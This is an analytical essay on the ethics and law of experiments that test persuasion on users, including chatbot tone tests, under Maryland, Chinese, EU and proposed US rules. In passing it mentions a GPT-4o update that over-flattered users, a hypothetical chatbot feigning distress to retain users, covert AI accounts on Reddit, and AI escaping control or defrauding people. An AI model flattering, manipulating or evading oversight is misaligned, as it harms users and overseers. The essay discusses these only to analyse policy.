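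*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem by having each of 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of the five scenarios, all but the one on self-driving cars, participants on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain.

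The critics had also warned that in such a design, describing an experiment reveals that a doctor or director is unsure what works, so people may be reacting to that doubt. Among respondents, 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options and 37% ranked it as the best.

### Later replications

Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the COVID-19 pandemic for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated an experiment below both of the options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Aversion was lowest for trials of new COVID drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody assumed doctors already knew the answer.

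A team from Aarhus and Boston universities found much less aversion to experiments. It ran seven online studies, some in other Western countries. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact repeat of an earlier study reproduced that study's result. The other six changed the wording and offered more ways to respond. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, an abstract for a talk, team member Mažar (2023) concludes that policymakers may not need to worry more about testing policies than about imposing them on everyone.

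Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team had changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which mattered. Some of the team's measures had also shown aversion. Together, the studies suggest that a substantial minority dislikes experiments as such, at least in medicine, and that its size depends heavily on the subject and the wording.

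Disapproval in a survey also doesn't mean people would stop an experiment. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought testing two ways of running it was the morally best option. But when another group knew their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment.

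Some participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data, but raising their chance of doing so from 10% to 90% made no significant difference. They were also choosing for other people, whereas someone who learns that a chatbot company has experimented on them is personally affected.

### The penalty for disclosure

None of these studies compares a company that announces an experiment with one that says nothing, so they don't directly measure the penalty for disclosure. Meyer and colleagues covered nine areas, none of which involved chatbots or political persuasion. They warned that policymakers who expect objections may run their experiments in secret or not at all, and companies could respond in the same way.

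The critics' view also gives companies a reason to hide experiments, though fewer of them. In an interview for Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn advises companies to tell users about their tests and to leave out any policy that people would reject on its own. That advice is little help to a company testing whether its chatbot can change votes unnoticed, because many people would object to a chatbot doing this whether or not it was part of an experiment. So even if the critics are right, companies have good reason to hide the tests of influence that outsiders most need to know about.

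Simonsohn also says that several companies, which he doesn't name, stopped working with academics on experiments after the backlash against Facebook's emotion study. If he is right, academics lost access because of bad publicity, even though the ethics rules had not changed.

The closest evidence to a measured penalty comes from government. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) ran a large experiment and found that a widely used program didn't work. They then showed disappointing results to a representative sample of Americans. Support for policy experiments stayed high, but people lost some trust in the competence and integrity of the institutions responsible. Explaining the value of unexpected findings restored some of that trust.

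People may have been punishing the failure rather than the experiment, in which case an institution could avoid the penalty by publishing only its successes, as critics already suspect technology companies of doing. Briscese and List also found that policymakers wanted fewer experiments after seeing the results. Briscese and List (2026) propose a further study that would ask policymakers how much public backlash they expect. Asking company managers the same question would be useful, because they decide whether to publish before they know how people will react.

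### Industry ties in social media research

Counts of papers and authors are better evidence of how much academics depend on companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied 295 articles about social media in leading journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or written papers with their employees within the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure policy.

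A reader could have found an industry tie in 20% of the articles by checking the authors' affiliations, funding notes and other statements. Public records showed ties in 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's policy appeared to cover.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, so a fairly small group accounts for many of the articles. The researchers added up the years in which each company had funded or collaborated with each author, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie, as did 34% of the academic editors who handled the articles.

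These figures could be too low because they rely on public records. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. But the figures also include slight ties. An author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee on an unrelated subject counts, even if the company had no influence on the article in question.

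Hidden funding is also hard to estimate from total numbers of recipients and papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) note that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, while a search found only 472 academic publications that acknowledge its money. Some of this gap may reflect undisclosed funding, but one grant can lead to several papers or to none.

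The 2026 count can't show whether companies shape scientists' work or seek out those who are already prominent and sympathetic, and it has no data on what ethics boards decided. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines. Universities can run such experiments with consenting volunteers and usually light review, so ethics rules are an unlikely reason to involve a company. Ties were scarce in research on how platforms behave, which is more likely to reveal harm from a company's product. This pattern fits companies' funding priorities better than an effort to avoid ethics boards, though the researchers who did the count could not establish its cause.

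### AI papers and hiring

For AI research as a whole, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading conferences that had at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020.

Most of this research involves no human participants, so ethics boards never review it. Pay and computing power are much more likely reasons for the shift than ethics rules. The figures might still miss a separate shift among the few researchers who study persuasion, and they end before ChatGPT gave companies hundreds of millions of conversations to study.

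Companies were also contributing a growing share of published AI research, so a count of scientists who moved to industry can't measure how much knowledge became private.

### Surveys about ethics boards

The most relevant survey of researchers, by Bo and colleagues, found that ethics compliance was a fairly minor difficulty, but a general rating doesn't show how many persuasion studies ethics boards delayed, changed or refused. A survey of people now at universities would also miss researchers who had already left for companies, and the claim that ethics rules push research into companies is partly about them.

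Jessica Vitak and three colleagues surveyed staff at 59 American university ethics boards and reported in 2017 that respondents disagreed about which studies of online data needed review. A proposal that runs into trouble at one university might therefore pass without difficulty at another.

At least one ethics board has let academics test persuasion on platform users without their consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* used Meta's A/B testing tool for advertisers to compare messages encouraging COVID-19 vaccination in six countries, and counted how many people clicked through to sign-up pages. The University of Texas at Austin's ethics board classed the study as exempt because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals.

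The researchers didn't have to get individual consent or a special agreement with Meta. But they had to rely on the company's assurance that its tool showed the messages to comparable groups at random, and they couldn't ask anyone whether an advertisement had changed their mind.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these surveys and counts measures displacement directly. To do that, researchers would need to know what happens to an experiment after a board stops it and what companies would have done anyway.

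Suppose several universities randomly assign 400 proposals for experiments on influence to lenient or strict review panels, 200 to each kind. The lenient panels approve 180 proposals and the strict ones approve 140, so strict review stops 40 more studies. Over the next few years, researchers with confidential access to companies' records look for tests of the same questions. They find company tests matching 48 of the proposals that went to lenient panels and 50 of those that went to strict panels.

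Counting the stopped studies that companies later ran would overstate displacement, because companies would have run some of those tests whatever the panels decided. Comparing the two groups removes that problem. Here, strict review led to only two extra company tests, or 5% of the 40 studies it stopped. With 200 proposals in each group, the margin of error is about 17 tests, so the result would rule out that companies took over most of the stopped studies, but not that they took over a third.

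The same researchers could check how many of the matching company tests led to a publication, and whether scientists who faced strict panels were more likely to take company jobs. They would also have to ask scientists about ideas they dropped before writing a proposal, because panels have no record of those.

A cheaper study could use the wider exemptions that HHS is considering. Universities may keep stricter policies of their own, so researchers could compare universities that adopt the exemptions with those that don't, before and after the change. This would show whether lighter review leads to more university experiments on persuasion, but researchers would need companies' records to learn whether companies ran fewer.

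## Laws that already apply to company experiments

If unequal rules keep knowledge about influence inside companies, less of it should stay there in places that hold companies and universities to the same rules. Maryland has had a law that does this since 2002, and China introduced its own version in 2023. The European Union mostly regulates AI products rather than research, but some of its rules limit what companies can test on people, and one gives outside researchers a legal way to get companies' data. However, a law that covers company experiments may not be enforced, and a company that fully obeys an ethics law can still keep its results private.

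### Maryland's 2002 law

According to Relias Media's *Are you up on your state's research requirements?*, Maryland passed a law on human-subject research after Ellen Roche died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. Under that law, reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), "a person may not conduct research using a human subject" unless the research follows the federal regulations. The law applies regardless of who pays for the research, and a company legally counts as a person. Virginia also requires consent and ethics review for privately funded research.

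Maryland's law uses the Common Rule's definition of research, so it covers a project only if the project is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. It also keeps the federal exemptions. In a letter approving the bill, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that the bill removed only the limits based on federal involvement. A company that pays consenting adults to argue with a chatbot for ten minutes can therefore use the same exemption as a professor. Citing federal advice, the Attorney General added that investigators should not decide for themselves whether their work is exempt.

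The statute also adopts "any subsequent revision" of the federal regulations. If the federal government widens the exemptions, as it is considering, the wider exemptions will automatically apply to companies in Maryland.

Maryland law goes beyond the federal rules by letting anyone request the minutes of an ethics board's meetings. The board must provide them within 30 days, after removing anything confidential or privileged. The University of Maryland Eastern Shore, a public university, includes this requirement in its board's written procedures. Under the Common Rule, minutes record the votes, the reasons for rejecting a study or requiring changes, and a summary of any dispute. Researchers could use them to count how often boards stop studies of persuasion, at least among proposals that reach a full board. The minutes would reveal little about the studies' findings, because boards do most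 of their work before a study begins.

The state attorney general can ask a court to prevent unlawful research, but can't duplicate a federal investigation or act where a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted. The statute sets no fines and doesn't require anyone to publish results.

### The complaint against Facebook and OkCupid

In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Maryland law covered Facebook's emotion study and OkCupid's false match scores. They wrote to Facebook on July 24 and to OkCupid on July 30, and Facebook replied on August 25, according to The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014). On September 23 they took the matter to Maryland's attorney general, Douglas Gansler.

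They argued that both companies had run research on people in Maryland without informed consent or an ethics board's approval, and that Maryland law no longer limited these requirements to federally funded research. As MediaPost reported, they asked Gansler to seek a court order stopping both companies from experimenting on users without informed consent.

They had also used the provision on minutes, but Facebook refused their request and OkCupid never answered. *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News, quotes Grimmelmann as saying this amounted to "admissions that they lack IRBs entirely." A company might refuse for other reasons, so a refusal is weaker evidence than an admission. The responses do show that the provision achieves little against a company that doesn't think the law covers it.

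Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor the Maryland law was designed for research "conducted under these circumstances." Techdirt, a technology news site, argued that Facebook and OkCupid were trying to improve their services, not to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and that calling a test "research" doesn't bring it under the legal definition. It warned that the professors' reading would require an ethics board for a website that tried out several headlines, a film studio that surveyed a test audience, or a company that asked people to compare Coke and Pepsi.

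Some of these examples are weak because Maryland kept exemptions for taste tests and many surveys, and a company that tests headlines only to pick the best one for its website isn't seeking generalizable knowledge.

The point about purpose is more serious, especially for Facebook. OkCupid wanted to know whether its formula worked, which looks like product testing, although its president later drew broader lessons about people. Rob Sherman, Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, told Schroeder that its experiment was meant to check reports that using Facebook made people less happy. That question concerns human psychology as well as the product, and Facebook helped publish the answer in a scientific journal. The statute makes no exception for product testing, though Schroeder thought such an exception was Facebook's best defense. Facebook would instead have to argue that product testing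 falls outside the statute's definition of research.

Maryland's 2002 statute applies to "all research using a human subject," although lawmakers probably weren't thinking of websites. A fiscal note from the General Assembly predicted that the bill would have no effect on small businesses, which suggests that lawmakers didn't expect a shop to need an ethics board to test two advertisements. But the note can't override the words of the statute.

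Gansler said his office would review the allegations and "see what if anything should be done." He wanted to meet the companies, and said they had already stopped the experiments and that Facebook had been willing to make changes in the past. He left office the following January. There is no public sign that the state ever took either company to court, so no judge has decided whether the law covers experiments like these.

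The complaint also showed that the law gives companies a reason to keep their experiments private. Because the law applies to studies that aim at general knowledge, a company is more vulnerable to a complaint if it publishes in a journal or invites a professor to help with the design. A company that runs the same test, writes an internal memo and tells nobody can more easily call it product development. If Maryland had enforced the law vigorously, it might have protected more users but reduced what the public learned.

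Grimmelmann and Henry also tried federal consumer law. They told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, that reasonable consumers would want to know about a company's research before deciding whether to use its service. Facebook had already agreed with the FTC in 2012 to 20 years of privacy obligations, including outside audits, but it maintained that the experiment didn't breach them. Consumer law differs from research ethics rules because a company may be able to satisfy it by disclosing its experiments clearly, without anyone independent judging whether they are safe.

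### China's ethics committees

China's rules do not depend on who funds the work, and they cover technology development as well as research. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments announced general measures on ethics review on October 8, 2023, according to Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Redefining AI Research Ethical Boundaries?* (2023). The measures apply to tests, surveys and observational studies with human subjects, and to scientific work that uses personal data, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Organizations whose research raises ethical concerns must set up a review committee. The translated measures list AI models that can manipulate public opinion among the work that needs review.

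In April 2026 ten Chinese government bodies issued more detailed measures for AI, effective immediately. They apply to AI research and development in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must establish AI ethics committees. An organization without a suitable committee can use an outside "service center" that local or national authorities have helped to set up.

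The person in charge of a project must submit, among other things:

- how the algorithm works and where its data come from;
- the products it is expected to lead to and who will use them;
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with a plan for emergencies.

At least five committee members must attend a review, including experts in AI, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or require changes. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can review the project under a simplified procedure, similar to expedited review in the United States. In most cases, committees must check on approved projects at least once a year, and they can suspend them.

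A Chinese committee has a broader task than an American ethics board because it also considers what will happen when people use the finished technology. It could therefore object to a persuasive chatbot even if the test itself was harmless. The things it must examine include social value, fairness, human control, transparency, accountability and privacy, but not the consent of research subjects, which the general measures of 2023 cover.

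Some projects also need a second review by government-organized experts. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) lists three kinds of development that require it: "human-machine fusion" systems that strongly affect people's behavior, psychological state or health; models and applications that can shape public opinion or social consciousness; and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. The experts examine the committee's first opinion and normally respond within 30 days. The committee then makes its final decision based on their advice, and must check on the project about every six months.

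The measures waive this second review for systems that already go through government registration or approval that includes ethical requirements, and they name the existing rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), written for European standards bodies, explains the exemption as a way to avoid duplicate paperwork. But the existing rules cover many of the services most able to influence the public, including chatbots open to everyone. The extra experts may never look at these projects, so whether anyone examines a particular experiment on users will depend on the company's own committee and on what the registration process covers.

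The measures create no penalties of their own, so violations are punished under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A grave breach of the personal information law, for example, can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover. But a company that skipped an ethics review without misusing anyone's data wouldn't necessarily have committed such a breach, so the penalty for ignoring the new rules is hard to predict.

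The reviews have a partly political purpose. CSET's introduction to its translation of the earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes them as a check that technology doesn't endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order." The final version keeps public order as a ground for review and singles out systems that can mobilize society. A committee might reject a study of how chatbots encourage people to question official claims, even if every participant had consented and the study posed them no risk. The rules offer people little protection from persuasion the government wants, because the government organizes the expert reviews.

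Organizations must register their committees on a national platform, along with any projects that need expert review, and file annual reports. The ministries share this information with one another. The measures don't require anyone to publish this information or the results of experiments. So the government may learn more about what companies are testing, while academics and the public learn little.

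### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI systems that companies sell or put into use. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned certain manipulative systems. The ban applies when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
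3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban limits influence but does not require any review of experiments. Much of what researchers call persuasion is legal under it, including a chatbot that changes voters' minds with accurate arguments. Proving a violation also requires evidence of harm, and the company usually has the best evidence. A company that counts return visits but never checks whether users are worse off will have few records that could show its chatbot violated the ban.

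The Act has two research exemptions, which treat academics and companies differently. The first covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a product is released, but not tests in real-world conditions. If a university in the EU had run the Zurich team's experiment, its software might have qualified for the first exemption, despite the deception. A company that ran the same experiment with its commercial chatbot couldn't use that exemption. In this respect European law is stricter on companies than on universities, the reverse of the American position. Under the Act's preamble, researchers should still follow recognized ethical standards.

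The Act does require informed consent for some real-world tests, but only of "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended to influence how people vote. A company that wants to test such a system on the public before release must submit a plan to a national authority, get its approval and register the test. The test must normally finish within six months, which can be extended once by another six. Before it begins, participants must be told its purpose and give their consent, and they can withdraw at any time. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, so the European rule on consent is stricter than the Common Rule, which allows waivers.

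Few A/B tests will come under these provisions. The rules cover trials that check whether a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, not changes to a product that people already use. An ordinary chatbot also isn't high-risk just because it sometimes discusses politics. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for systems intended to influence votes. When a company registers a test, the details go to the authorities, and the public sees them only if the company agrees.

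A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Developers must assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't easily detect.

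OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's legal duties still apply to it. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. Developers send the office their full assessments, but they promise to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code doesn't require developers to tell users about an experiment or release the findings.

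### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closest to making companies share what they know. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. Since October 29, 2025, researchers have been able to apply for these companies' internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator vets them and then orders the company to provide the data.

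The project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health, children or mental well-being, or assess what companies do about them. Many studies of persuasion could qualify. The Commission's detailed rules mention A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can request. Companies also have to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what they can ask for.

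A company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The law also doesn't let researchers run their own experiments. A professor could ask what happened when a platform changed its ranking of political posts, but couldn't make the platform assign users to a different ranking or survey them afterwards about their opinions.

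Whether this helps with chatbots depends on which services the Commission designates. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But designation as a search engine might cover only part of what ChatGPT does. Studying the private conversations in which it could influence people would also raise harder privacy questions than studying public posts.

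Regulators have begun to enforce the law's separate and simpler right to study public posts. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get this data. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers. That obstruction concerned public posts, so the fine doesn't establish how regulators will handle a request for unpublished experiments.

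### The chatbot test under each law

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example tests its warmer tone on half of 200,000 users. How each law applies to the test depends on where the users live and sometimes on why the company is running it.

| Law | Company wants to choose a tone | Company wants to study human attachment | University lab runs the study on its own chatbot | What outsiders could see |
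|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's 2002 law | Probably not covered | Ethics review, plus consent or a waiver, unless exempt | Same as for the company's study | Minutes, if a full board discussed it |
| China's measures | Committee review if the change poses ethical risks, perhaps simplified | Committee review, perhaps by government experts too | Same as for the company's study | Nothing guaranteed |
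| EU AI Act | Legal unless manipulative and likely to cause significant harm | Same | Probably exempt if the chatbot exists only for research | Nothing guaranteed |
| EU Digital Services Act | No approval needed | No approval needed | Not covered | Results on request by vetted researchers, if the service is designated |

The company can avoid Maryland's law by leaving the state's residents out of the experiment. Maryland has about 1.8% of the US population, so if the users are all American and spread evenly, roughly 3,600 of them live there. Excluding them would make the margin of error less than 1% larger. The company could therefore comply with the strictest reading of the law and learn almost as much, without using an ethics board or publishing anything. Excluding the whole EU or China would be a greater loss, because the company couldn't use the experiment to learn about users there.

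The Chinese rules could make a difference if the chatbot were a companion for lonely people. The company's committee would have to consider dependence, a risk that return visits don't measure. The government might also require expert review, but it's unclear whether a companion chatbot counts as a "human-machine fusion" system, and the chatbot might be exempt if it were already registered as a generative AI service. The company probably wouldn't violate the EU's ban if the warm tone only made people somewhat more attached. A violation would be more likely if the company had the chatbot feign distress whenever users tried to leave, and vulnerable people were seriously harmed.

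China is in principle the best place to test whether holding companies and universities to the same rules makes more knowledge public, because its rules cover both across a very large market. If unequal ethics review were the main reason companies elsewhere keep their findings on influence private, Chinese companies should have begun publishing more of theirs since 2023. A comparison would be hard to interpret, though, because censorship and commercial secrecy also affect what Chinese companies publish. Maryland is an even weaker test, because its universities already reviewed most research with human subjects before 2002, and the state has never shown that it will apply the law to a technology company.

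## Proposals for shared review and disclosure

Maryland's law may not cover an experiment if the company is running it to improve a product. Between 2019 and 2023, a group of US senators tried three times to avoid that problem by regulating large platforms' experiments regardless of purpose. Academics have proposed voluntary review for companies and firmer standards for risky university studies. Several US bills from 2026 would bring outside evaluators into AI companies.

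### The DETOUR Act

Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in 2019. The bill mainly targeted "dark patterns," designs that trick people into giving up personal data, as the political news site Ripon Advance reported. It also covered experiments on users.

The second version, the U.S. Senate's *DETOUR Act* (2021), applied to online services with more than 100 million "authenticated users" in any 30-day period. A company of that size would have had to:

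- get informed consent from every user it sorted into groups for a behavioral experiment (a child's agreement would not count, and neither would accepting the terms of service);
- tell the users involved, at least every 90 days, the general purpose of the research;
- tell the public, equally often, about experiments meant to promote engagement or "product conversion," which means turning visitors into customers;
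- set up a review board with the power to approve, change or refuse any behavioral research on its users;
- register the board with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including its members' pay and conflicts of interest.

The bill defined behavioral research broadly enough to include most A/B tests. The FTC would have enforced it like its own rules against unfair and deceptive practices, which carry financial penalties. A company that discovered it lacked proper consent would have had two business days to get it. If it failed, it would have had to delete the data or, if that wasn't possible, stop the research.

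The bill's consent requirement was stricter than the Common Rule's because it had no waiver for low-risk studies. A university board might have let academics run Facebook's emotion study without participants' consent, but the bill would have required Facebook to get it.

The proposal was much weaker on publication. Companies would have had to disclose that they were running experiments, and roughly why, but not what they found, so the public would have learned almost nothing new about how influence works. A company testing whether its chatbot could change votes would have had to tell only the users involved, unless it also hoped to increase engagement or sales.

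Companies could still have run large tests if they had needed users' consent. Suppose the chatbot company invites 200,000 users to join its test of a warmer tone and only 10% agree. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between 41% and 43% is about 1.4 points, so the company can detect the effect. But the people who agree may be its keenest users, and they may behave differently because they know about the test.

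The third version covered far fewer experiments. It applied only to research with interventions "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions of users." It also let users withdraw after consenting and did not recognize consent from anyone under 17. An unofficial copy, *DETOUR Act* (2023), is available in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

The new definition fits Facebook's emotion study closely, but it leaves out much of what researchers mean by persuasion. A chatbot that changes people's views on immigration with accurate facts isn't necessarily designed to alter their emotions. It's unclear whether the definition covers OkCupid's false match scores. The definition also depends on intent, so the chatbot company could say that it designed the warmer tone to bring people back, not to make them feel anything, which would raise the same difficulty as Maryland's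 law.

The bill had sponsors from both parties, and by 2022 the American Psychological Association supported it (Office of Senator Warner, 2022). Congress never passed it. AGORA lists the 2023 version as defunct, and the sponsors don't appear to have introduced another.

Critics thought the bill was too vague. *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC*, an article about the first version from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, points out that the bill never defined "authenticated user." The law might cover just Facebook, Instagram and Messenger if only Americans with accounts counted, but it could extend to the New York Times and ESPN if every visitor did. Among chatbots, ChatGPT would probably be covered if users worldwide counted, but a companion app with two million lonely customers would not, although its experiments could do them more harm.

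The think tank also warned that companies would have to report every small change to their algorithms, which would help spammers get around their filters. This danger looks smaller under the 2021 text, because users would have learned only the general purpose of a test, and a test of a spam filter is unlikely to count as promoting engagement or sales.

### Review inside companies

Ryan Calo, the law professor who criticized Meyer's defense of corporate experiments, had suggested a less formal kind of review in 2013. In a short essay he called a thought experiment, he proposed "consumer subject review boards," small committees inside companies that would examine plans to study consumers. Members would have varied training and apply principles set in advance, much as university boards apply the Belmont Report.

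Calo's idea suits companies because a committee of employees can work quickly and see confidential plans. It also covers studies of existing data, which can reveal people's weaknesses without any experiment. But a company could ignore its committee or never create one. In 2015 the Obama administration published a draft privacy law that would have given companies an incentive by relaxing some of their duties if an FTC-approved review board supervised their data analysis, but Congress didn't enact it.

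Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) propose a more detailed plan in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*. They call their approach "soft ethics," meaning what companies should do beyond obeying the law. Boards of employees and outsiders, such as academics, would review any A/B test that poses more than minimal risk. Companies would publish the boards' reviews or release them on request.

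For each test, a company would also fill in an "A/B Test Card" with 15 questions. Some cover consent, deception and vulnerable users. Others cover whether the company will share null results and anonymized data, and when it would stop the test. To help decide when to stop, Polonioli and colleagues suggest "guardrail" measurements that track harm to users, as companies already track damage to their business. A guardrail for flattery might have helped OpenAI with its GPT-4o update, which flattered users too much.

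For riskier tests, the company would pay participants, perhaps with free access to premium features. People would then know they were in an experiment, and the cost would discourage unnecessary experiments. For low-risk tests where asking for consent first is impractical, the plan would let the company offer an opt-out or notify participants afterwards.

To avoid delays, the proposal would let employees on the board approve a test without the outside members if the review had taken too long and the employees all agreed. A company in a hurry could deliberately delay the review to bypass them, which would undo much of the proposal's benefit. A safer rule would let the company start a small, reversible version of the test while it waited for the outside members.

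### Exposing people to harm on purpose

In medicine, a challenge study deliberately infects healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or a drug. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to research that deliberately introduces social risks, such as deception, loss of privacy or disruption of a group. Its definition covers studies done with consent, such as surveys about conspiracy theories, and studies done without it, such as the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

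Even a survey can do some harm. Sen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Clifford and Sullivan asked people 18 questions about conspiracy theories and followed them for weeks. Belief in the theories rose by 3%. The researchers could mostly prevent this by wording the questions to offer another explanation alongside the conspiracy theory.

The medical comparison is most useful for deciding how much exposure to allow. Doctors who expose volunteers to a pathogen use the lowest dose that will answer their research question. Sen and colleagues want social scientists to plan the frequency, intensity and duration of participants' exposure to harmful material, and to check on them later.

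In a study of emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, researchers might tell 50 adult volunteers that a companion chatbot will try to make them attached to it, and begin with one conversation a week. The volunteers would move to daily conversations only if none of them showed signs of harm. A first stage this small can rule out only common harms. If none of *n* people is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which is 6% for 50 people and 1% for 300.

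Sen and colleagues also suggest screening out people who are especially susceptible to misinformation, for instance because their jobs are insecure. This protects them, but a study that excludes the people most at risk may underestimate the danger of a product that anyone can use. Polonioli and colleagues would exclude vulnerable users from A/B tests too, but a company may have to collect more sensitive data to identify them.

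When researchers can't ask for consent or protect people during a study, Sen and colleagues would have them:

1. justify the deception to an oversight board;
2. show that no less harmful method would work;
3. limit how much people are exposed to, and how upsetting it is;
4. debrief them afterwards where possible, and let them withdraw their data;
5. get permission from the community, for example from moderators;
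6. be open about the study's methods and limits.

The Zurich team would have failed the fifth test and probably the second, given how much researchers have since learned from volunteers. Most of these duties resemble the conditions under which American review boards already waive consent, and the main addition is getting the community's permission.

### Asking the community first

Some experiments, like the one on Reddit, may harm a group more than any individual in it. In another case that Sen and colleagues discuss, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether they would notice the flaws. The maintainers lost time and had reason to trust later contributors less.

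Consultation can reveal such risks before a study begins. Sen and colleagues say it should not replace individual consent, and that the effort put into it should match the risk. They admit that it can be hard to say who belongs to a community or who speaks for it. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView, for example, know their forum well, but its members didn't elect them.

Researchers could consult a forum without ruining a covert study. Moderators could announce that researchers may run AI accounts there at some point in the next year, and let members opt out. Members would know that deception was possible but not which comments came from AI accounts. The notice might make them more suspicious than usual, in which case the study would underestimate how persuasive a real propagandist could be.

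Sen and colleagues also count the platform among those who could give permission. That is riskier for research. If ethics boards began to require the owner's permission, companies could block any independent study of their products that was likely to embarrass them, and more knowledge about influence would stay inside those companies. A forum's volunteer moderators are better placed to speak for its members than its owner is. Private chatbots have no moderators, so researchers would need a substitute, such as a panel of ordinary users.

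### Would the 2026 AI bills cover persuasion?

Several bills in Congress would make AI companies accept outside evaluation. The evaluators could narrow the gap between what companies and outsiders know, but only if the law required them to examine persuasion.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors every year. Government-licensed organizations would assess the largest of these developers. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

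All of this concerns "catastrophic risk," which means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to develop a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. An election decided by AI propaganda would not qualify by itself.

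Fraud is the most likely way for persuasion to come under the bill, which covers theft "by false pretense" that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a model acting alone tricked a million people out of a little over $1,000 each, the losses would be large enough, but someone would still have to show that they came from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that drops the single-incident condition, which might allow small losses from separate incidents to be counted together.

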